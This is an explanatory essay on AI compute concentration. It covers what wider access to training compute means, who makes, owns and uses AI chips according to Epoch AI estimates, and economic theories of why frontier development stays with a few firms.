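# Does wide access to training compute change the incentives of AI development, and what would reverse a concentration of capability?

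## What does wider access to training compute mean, and what is it supposed to change?

Training compute is the computation used to build an artificial intelligence model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. The most capable models need so much of it that only a handful of companies build them. Various engineers, investors and researchers want to spread training capacity among many more parties, and some of them expect the leading companies to behave differently once outsiders can build comparable models. Wider access might instead just add weaker competitors and leave the leaders' incentives unchanged.

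### What training involves and how to count it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Training sets the weights. Many chips each process part of a batch of data, compute how the weights should change to fit it a little better, share their results with one another and start on the next batch. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 such rounds, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Because the chips exchange so much data, developers have traditionally put them in one building and connected them with very fast cables.

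The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Inference means running a trained model, as happens whenever somebody asks it a question. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate a great many attempts. Epoch AI explains that the machines generating these attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model's weights, so this part of training is better suited to scattered computers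 than pre-training is.

There are two usual ways to estimate how much compute a model took, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out both. For a language model one can count the arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: two when data runs forward through the network, and four in the backward calculation that works out the corrections. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, each seen once, therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

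The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives an example. Pre-training took roughly 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and reached 21% of it. That comes to about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the remaining stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10²². At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, all the stages together cost about €500,000. Leading companies seldom publish figures this complete. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of about 31 times in either direction for its most speculative estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.

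FLOP measure work done. Analysts measure the capacity to do work by converting different chips into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024, and adding them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but fairly crude, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that includes both. Slow links matter even more for computers on home internet connections, which could total as many H100-equivalents as a data center and still train a model far more slowly.

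A finished model's training compute also understates the compute needed to develop it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its 2024 R&D compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders who matched the compute of one of those final runs would still have to discover or copy what OpenAI learned from its experiments.

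### Four meanings of "wider access"

People use the phrase, and its grander cousin "democratising AI", for at least four different things.

The most familiar form of wider access is cheaper or rentable compute. A university or a mid-sized company can afford to spend half a million euros on compute, and it can rent that compute without owning a data center. But this is far less than the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Capability can also stay concentrated when compute is rented. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Lower prices also benefit the largest customers.

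Under public provision, a government, university or donor pays for machines and allocates time on them. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists grants of cluster time among the ways to include groups with few resources, although the grantors it describes are AI developers. It also says that limits on compute help stop malicious actors from building or modifying large models, so grantors should weigh the risk of providing it. Grantors also keep a good deal of power because they choose the recipients.

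Pooled training is the most ambitious of the four. Many separate owners link their computers over the internet and train one model across all of them. If it worked at scale, people who could not afford to train a frontier model alone could train one together, without asking a cloud company or a ministry for access.

Developers can also release finished models by publishing the weights, which anyone can then download and run. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) observes that these open-weight models most help parties who could not train such a model themselves. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that for-profit companies develop most large generative models, including open ones, and that a released model still contains its maker's key decisions and data. Users can adapt the model but cannot make the company release the next one. Distillation,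 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, spreads a capability cheaply but similarly depends on someone having already built the stronger model.

A country could therefore have many people running excellent open-weight models but no capacity to train one. Much of the optimism about access seems to come from confusing the ability to run models with the ability to train them.

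### Where the chips stand and who controls them

The word "decentralised" also causes confusion. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose distinguishing it from "distributed". In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run across several distant data centers; their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central entity coordinates the work; their example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect organised on chips in several continents. "Multi-site training" and "pooled training" are plainer names for roughly the same two cases and are harder to confuse.

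Decentralized training is often confused with wider access to training compute. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses "decentralized" mainly for large companies that split a training run among their own sites because no single site can get enough electricity. This doesn't reduce the companies' power. Kryś and colleagues expect it to help the companies get around energy constraints and reinforce their dominance.

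Techniques that let chips exchange updates less often help a giant company with ten sites as well as a thousand strangers with one machine each. A technical advance is therefore weak evidence by itself that power will spread. Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm CoinFund holds stakes in decentralised AI companies, overlooks this in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) when he counts Google DeepMind's work on decentralisation as a sign that the outsiders are winning. Epoch AI's more mundane explanation is that such techniques help a company reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

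Pooled training is also a broader category than the one Kryś and colleagues define. They say no training protocol is fully decentralised yet. Usually a single server merges the updates, or an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. Thousands of people can therefore own the chips while one startup decides what to train and what to do with the weights.

### The incentives at issue

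An incentive is structural when it comes from a company's costs, market position and rivals. It would affect whoever ran the company, so replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one would not remove it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, arguing that sorting the dangers into accidents and misuse obscures how a technology can create risk by shaping the environment and the incentives people face.

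Four incentives matter for frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest level of capability. They have reason to outspend their rivals, since more compute has tended to produce better models. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. They have reason to keep their methods secret, because a competitor who learns them benefits without paying for the research. They also have reason to release early, before a competitor takes the customers, and to put fewer resources into safety work. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled the trade-off between speed and safety. The Harris School of Public Policy summarises their premise as being that resources used to move faster cannot also be used to make systems safer.

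The best recent evidence on whether this is structural or just the choices of a few ambitious people is a change of policy at Anthropic. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February, it replaced the policy containing that pledge and dropped the pledge (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

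A company that has just dropped a burdensome promise has a motive to blame the competition, but employees have said something similar. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 people, including senior figures from all the major Western laboratories, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. People in a position to slow their own company wanted someone outside to make it possible for all the companies to slow down together, which is roughly what one would expect if the pressure came from their competitive situation.

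Wider access might not push all four incentives in the same direction. If a huge budget no longer bought a lasting lead, developers would have less reason to outspend each other. But having more rivals could also make them more eager to release early and more tempted to skimp on testing.

### The argument in five steps

The people who advance the argument are mostly building or funding the networks, and include Brukhman and Alexander Long of the startup Pluralis Research. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) also makes the argument. The doubters are mostly analysts of compute and its governance, such as Epoch AI and Kryś and colleagues. Advocates tend to present the argument as one claim, but it is easier to judge as five, any of which could turn out false.

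1. Many parties can train one model together. Home connections are slow and volunteers' machines drop out. Epoch AI nevertheless considers pooled training technically feasible even at frontier scale. Ege Erdil, whom Transformer interviewed as a researcher at the same organisation, thought frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible.

2. They can gather enough compute. Up to the end of 2025 the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. Brukhman cites Epoch AI's growth rates to argue that the gap is bound to close. Epoch AI, looking at its own numbers, does not expect that this decade.

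3. They have reason to contribute, and they keep control of the result. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, doubts that volunteers will ever be enough and proposes to pay contributors with part-ownership of the model. His scheme requires that nobody can extract the full weights, since anyone who did could run the model more cheaply elsewhere and leave the contributors' shares worthless.

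4. The leading firms' payoffs change as a result. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, wrote that a successful pooled run would alter the number of potential players, which is a weaker claim. To change payoffs the newcomers have to take customers from the leaders or force down their prices, or at least make them expect it. Clark went further in 2026: Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, suggested that the technique could move the frontier from "compute singletons" to a larger collective, provided that it caught up, and he judged it a long way from doing so. Kryś and colleagues add that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) can quickly adopt any useful innovation themselves.

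5. The change is for the better. Long argues that transparency and shared governance would lower the overall risk, although he also describes a "No-Off Problem": nobody could unilaterally halt a model that a whole network had trained. Others might want the opposite remedy. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* mentions that a follower of the philosopher John Rawls could choose to leave control of AI with trusted parties and share out the gains through taxes and a basic income.

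Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 17% chance. That estimate is somewhat too low because "enough compute" is a matter of degree, and a pooled model that trailed the frontier could still affect prices where buyers don't need the best model. Leading firms can also face rivals without pooling. A company can release a strong open-weight model, or a government can pay for one, without solving any of the problems of joint training. Researchers can already study whether such rivals change what the leaders do, regardless of how pooled training turns out.

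## How concentrated is AI compute today?

How concentrated AI compute is depends on whether one looks at who makes AI chips, who owns them or who uses them, because different companies dominate each group. The public figures for all three come mostly from Epoch AI, which estimates many of them because companies seldom disclose how many chips they buy or run.

### Who makes the chips

Chips designed by Nvidia provided more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity as of late 2025 and made up about half of all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google came second, mainly with its TPU chips, which it installs in its own data centers. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

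Supply is even more concentrated further up the chain. All of these designers except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC in turn needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

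The two tightest constraints on AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. A newcomer with a good chip design would therefore have had to compete with these four companies for memory and packaging.

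All this limits how much compute the world can add in a year, but it doesn't by itself determine who can train models, since Nvidia sells to a fairly wide range of customers.

### Who owns them

At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks added about another 3% of the world stock.

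Epoch AI gets these numbers by dividing total chip sales among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle with the help of analysts' estimates, and roughly checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It counts Google's and Amazon's own chips as belonging to those companies. The remaining chips go into a category called "Other", about which much less is known.

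The method is reasonable, but errors in one part affect the rest. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That probably explains why Epoch AI also published a lower figure for the five companies, about two-thirds. The totals also count chips once the manufacturer has sold them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists some chips as belonging to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them.

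The 71% figure is the latest in its series, because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were unfinished when Epoch AI calculated it. Newer evidence is mixed. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may belong to companies other than Google, since Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to customers such as Anthropic.

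### Who uses them

In 2025 OpenAI rented its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more compute than their AI laboratories get. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

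As a result, Anthropic depends on Google for compute while competing with Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind. A company can also reach the frontier without owning many chips if it can afford to rent enough of them.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute that five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
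|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its data centers |

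The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, close to the capacity-based estimate.

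Anthropic's number depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is not a neutral source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill raises some doubt about the memo. Anthropic paid about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, yet on these figures it ended the year with roughly three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year might explain the difference. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which gives the memo some independent support.

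The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable. DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could be from 32% to 67%, and Epoch AI calls its split of Meta's compute "vibe-sy". OpenAI may well have had the most compute of the five, but DeepMind could have been ahead.

There are no equivalent estimates yet for 2026, but the distribution has changed. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. SpaceX was building so quickly that its own lab still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Even Google, the largest owner of compute, signed a deal to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips starting in October.

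### What is left for everyone else

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, which would make the five developers' share 38%, and about 12 million if it takes two, which would make it 51%. The 51% figure is a little too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the share is "probably under half", which seems right.

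Assuming the shorter delay, that left around 10 million H100-equivalents held by others. One percent of that would match the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 to train frontier models.

But most of the remaining compute is already in use. Some of it recommends videos and places advertisements, and Meta, which earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, is unlikely to give up that revenue to let someone else train a language model. Some is used for image generation, biology and robotics, and some runs open-weight models or belongs to smaller language-model developers. Microsoft also uses some to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out.

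Contracts tie up much of the rented capacity, often for about five years. Spare capacity is also getting scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Anyone who wants to rent a large block of chips for training has to outbid companies that can earn money immediately by running finished models on them.

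A newcomer looking to rent compute would also find mostly the same large companies offering it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), although that figure covers all cloud services, not just AI compute.

The five developers' share of the world's *training* compute is probably well above their share of all compute, because they devote a large part of theirs to research and training (about half, in OpenAI's case in 2025). Much of the rest of the world's compute runs models that have already been trained.

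### How far the leaders' share can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working compute between them at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration of where this could lead. Suppose the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

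share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (Epoch AI gives about 40% and 80%). It would pass 100% after roughly five and a half years, so the assumptions must fail before then.

The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates, and both have probably changed. The world's stock tripled in 2025, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of 2.6 times over a year. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5 times a year. Chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so its compute would grow about 3.5 times a year. The table shows the results of the same formula for these rates and for a slower one, assuming Anthropic keeps pace with OpenAI.

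| Two firms' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% |
| 4× | 2.6× | 59% | Over 100% |
| 3.5× | 2.6× | 42% | 88% |
| 3× | 2.6× | 29% | 41% |

The updated rates in the third row give nearly the same result as the original illustration. But if the two firms' compute grows at only 3×, they still have well under half of the world's compute after five years.

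A lack of money is most likely to slow them down. Anthropic can outbid other customers because its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but growth that fast is unlikely to continue for long. The hyperscalers, the cloud companies that build the data centers, also face financial limits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (June 2026), their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside finance to keep building at that pace.

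World supply might also grow faster than expected, which would hold down the two firms' share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that wrote a detailed scenario of AI's near future, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year from March 2025, and so far it has grown faster. Shortages of memory or packaging would slow supply growth, but they would also make it harder for the leaders to keep quadrupling their compute. The other large developers want the same chips, and if DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI grow just as quickly, the leading group will reach the limit of world supply sooner than two firms would.

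Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that growth in spending, progress would continue, because even constant spending adds new and better chips each year, but the leaders would lose the rapid growth in compute that has driven much of their improvement.

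OpenAI and Anthropic, which were using about 3.3 gigawatts of compute between them at the end of 2025, are still planning for much more. A partnership between Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone aims to enable over 20 gigawatts for the two developers by the end of 2028, according to the trade publication CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If OpenAI and Anthropic own some of the new machines instead of renting them, the hyperscalers' 71% share could fall even if smaller developers get no more compute.

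## Why does frontier development end up with a few firms?

Frontier development is concentrated partly because of economies of scale, since the companies that use the most compute also have the most customers to help pay for it. Competition explains much of the rest, because the leaders keep spending more to outdo one another and few others can keep up.

### High fixed costs and low running costs

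A developer pays to build a model once and then pays a small amount each time somebody uses it. If F is the fixed cost of building the model, c the cost of each use and q the number of uses, then:

average cost per use = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and one cent per use to run. If a developer's model is used 200 billion times, its average cost is 1.5 cents per use. A rival with an equally good model but only 10 billion uses has an average cost of 11 cents, so it would have to charge about seven times as much to break even.

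Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) applies this reasoning to the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The biggest fixed cost is pre-training. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting a trained model to a particular purpose costs much less, and running it costs less still. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can copyedit, plan a holiday and check computer code. Its developer can spread the training cost across all those markets, whereas a company that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

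The fixed cost has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used in frontier models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years, while spending on it grew about threefold a year because chips got cheaper. If the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer and fewer developers and would move towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market is growing too, and they think it is unclear whether the market or the fixed cost will grow faster.

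### How a lead could become permanent

Some markets "tip", meaning that many companies enter, lose money for years and drop out, until one or a few survivors can charge monopoly prices. This happened with several digital platforms in the 2000s, and Korinek and Vipra ask whether the AI market could tip too.

The comparison with digital platforms holds only in part. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Habit makes users slow to switch, as it did with the platforms. Developers can also train on data from their users, although Korinek and Vipra don't consider this data the main source of better models.

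A laboratory with better models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. The platforms lacked this mechanism. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the laboratory's lead could keep growing until nobody else can compete.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of production, could also entrench the leaders. Google designs chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail. Such a company can favor its own products or refuse to supply its rivals. It can also charge less because it avoids paying a markup at every stage, so competition authorities can't assume that integration harms customers. Contracts can have similar effects. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and they warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI.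 OpenAI now rents from other cloud companies too, so that danger has receded.

### Competition among the leaders has been fierce

The market had not tipped toward a single dominant firm by the end of 2024. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. OpenAI's best model would have beaten the second-placed model, from Google DeepMind, only about 55% of the time, and the fourth-placed one, from Anthropic, about 58%. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months and cut the cost of its output by 92%.

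Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, companies with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the marginal cost, c, leaving nothing to pay for the fixed cost, F.

Elon Musk's xAI entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, but Korinek and Vipra conclude only that the market is contestable for somebody "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Revenue was far more concentrated than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI.

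Fierce price competition can reduce the number of firms. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising investment requirements were an important reason for all three deals.

*Up the Stack* predicts that once the industry matures, the price of using a model will approach the cost of running it, leaving model developers little lasting profit. They would then have to earn their profits elsewhere or keep offering something better than the models that others sell at cost.

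### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies compete by spending on quality or advertising. The book centres on sunk costs, which a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology fixes them, as with the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend and can spend more to outdo each other.

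When a market grows, the number of companies it can support depends on whether the sunk cost of competing stays fixed or rises with competition. Suppose customers pay a total of 10 above running costs, and each company has to recover a sunk cost of 1. The market has room for ten equal companies. If the market grows tenfold and the sunk cost stays at 1, it has room for 100. But if competition pushes the sunk cost up to 10, it still has room for only ten.

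Berry and Waldfogel (2002), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, show why companies would push it up. In their version of the theory, a company's profit is:

profit = M × V − F

A company's profit per potential customer, before fixed costs, depends on its own quality and on its rivals'. Suppose an improvement in quality adds $100 million to fixed costs and $2 to profit per potential customer. In a market of 10 million potential customers, it brings in $20 million and isn't worth making. In a market of 100 million, it brings in $200 million and is worth making. Rivals can do the same calculation, so all the companies have reason to spend more on quality as the market grows.

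A weaker company can't easily survive by charging less, either. If better quality adds little to the cost of each unit, the company with the best product can match a low price and take the customers. A cheaper product can survive when quality raises the cost of every unit. For example, an expensive restaurant needs better ingredients and more staff for each meal, so McDonald's would still have a market even if the restaurant sold its food at cost.

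Berry and Waldfogel tested this by comparing restaurants with daily newspapers, whose reporters cost the same however many copies the paper sells. The average American metropolitan area in their data had about 470 restaurants and three daily papers. They found that in larger cities, restaurants covered a wider range of quality and each kept a small share of the market. Newspapers in larger cities were better, as measured by their length, reporting staff and Pulitzer Prizes, but the newspaper market did not fragment.

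Sutton also examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of his predictions, including that market growth lowers the minimum level of concentration faster when sunk costs are exogenous. However, the theory only sets a minimum level of concentration. It doesn't determine which companies will survive, and the leader can change often while the number of leaders stays small.

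### Does frontier AI fit the theory?

Frontier development mostly does end up with a few firms. Research and training are sunk costs, since a developer can't recover the electricity and chip time spent on a model nobody wants. Developers have also spent far more as the market has grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, which is a running cost, so the figures overstate the growth in sunk costs.

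The market has grown much faster than the number of leading companies. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the entire generative AI market in 2023. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was ten times that. Yet the top four laboratories in their November 2024 ranking (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) were all still among the largest American users of compute at the end of 2025. Sutton's theory predicts this pattern, although a couple of years is a short test.

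Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their quality comes from extra compute on each question. Customers with easy questions may prefer something cheaper, which should leave more room for smaller developers than if quality depended on training alone.

Frontier AI may be harsher than Sutton's food and drink markets in one respect, which is how quickly the product loses its value. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model an industry in which customers judge each AI model against its rivals. A leader that stops improving loses value even though its model works exactly as well as before. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The value falls at this rate:

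rate of loss = δ₀ + g × [1 + θ(1 − 1/N)]

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear and upkeep, g is the growth rate of the technological frontier, θ measures how strongly customers prefer more capable models, and N is the number of competing developers. If θ is 2, the bracket equals 2 with two developers and 2.6 with five, and it never exceeds 3. Each new competitor therefore adds less pressure to keep investing than the one before, and going from two developers to five adds more than all later entrants combined.

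In practice, a lead at the frontier can be short. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, into a single index. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later with a lead of 2.4 points. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. But the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2.4-point lead is about two months of progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon be competing with models its customers could run themselves.

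The Red Queen model is weaker evidence about why the race continues. Zhang and Zhang assume that the value of an AI model depends on its rivals and that the frontier advances at a constant rate whatever the companies do. But the frontier advances largely because the leaders spend so much, so if they all slowed down together, the pressure on each of them should ease. Zhang and Zhang also argue that a rival's improvement always reduces the value of a company's own capability, but their argument works only for companies with less than half the market.

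In the same model, if developers learn from their users' data faster than the data go out of date, a small lead grows until one developer has a monopoly. This would require user data to be very valuable, which Korinek and Vipra doubt. Frontier AI looks more like a market with a small, changing group of leaders than one about to become a monopoly.

### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Compute keeps getting cheaper and developers keep finding ways to train with less of it, so the high cost of entry might seem temporary. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

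They write the relationship as two steps. Money buys computation at a rate set by the hardware, and algorithms turn the computation into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(money))

As both functions improve over time, more parties can afford to reach an old level of performance (the access effect). The same money also buys higher performance than before, including for the largest spenders (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) earlier drew the same distinction for techniques that let developers train on less data.

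Take two developers with budgets of 1 and 10, and let compute become ten times cheaper for both.

| Situation | Smaller developer's compute | Larger developer's compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Compute is ten times cheaper | 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
| The larger developer also triples its budget | 10 | 300 | 1 to 30 |

The smaller developer can now build what only the larger one could build before, but the larger one still has ten times as much compute. If each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount, the gap in performance is also unchanged.

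The delay before the smaller developer catches up with the larger one's old level can shrink, though. If the cost falls by a factor of g every year and both budgets stay the same, that delay is:

delay in years = log 10 / log g

Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year, which puts the smaller developer roughly 22 months behind. Estimates for recent language models vary widely. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant found it plausible that the requirements for reaching a given benchmark score fall 16- to 26-fold each year, but thought this overstated progress in algorithms. At that rate, the delay would be eight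 to ten months. Faster progress therefore shortens the smaller developer's delay without reducing its disadvantage in compute.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown. If the larger developer tripled its budget every year and the smaller one didn't increase its own, then at the image-recognition rate the delay would grow by more than five months a year. The example also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described its methods for GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Internal teams at Google and Amazon can probably also use their companies' chips earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can.

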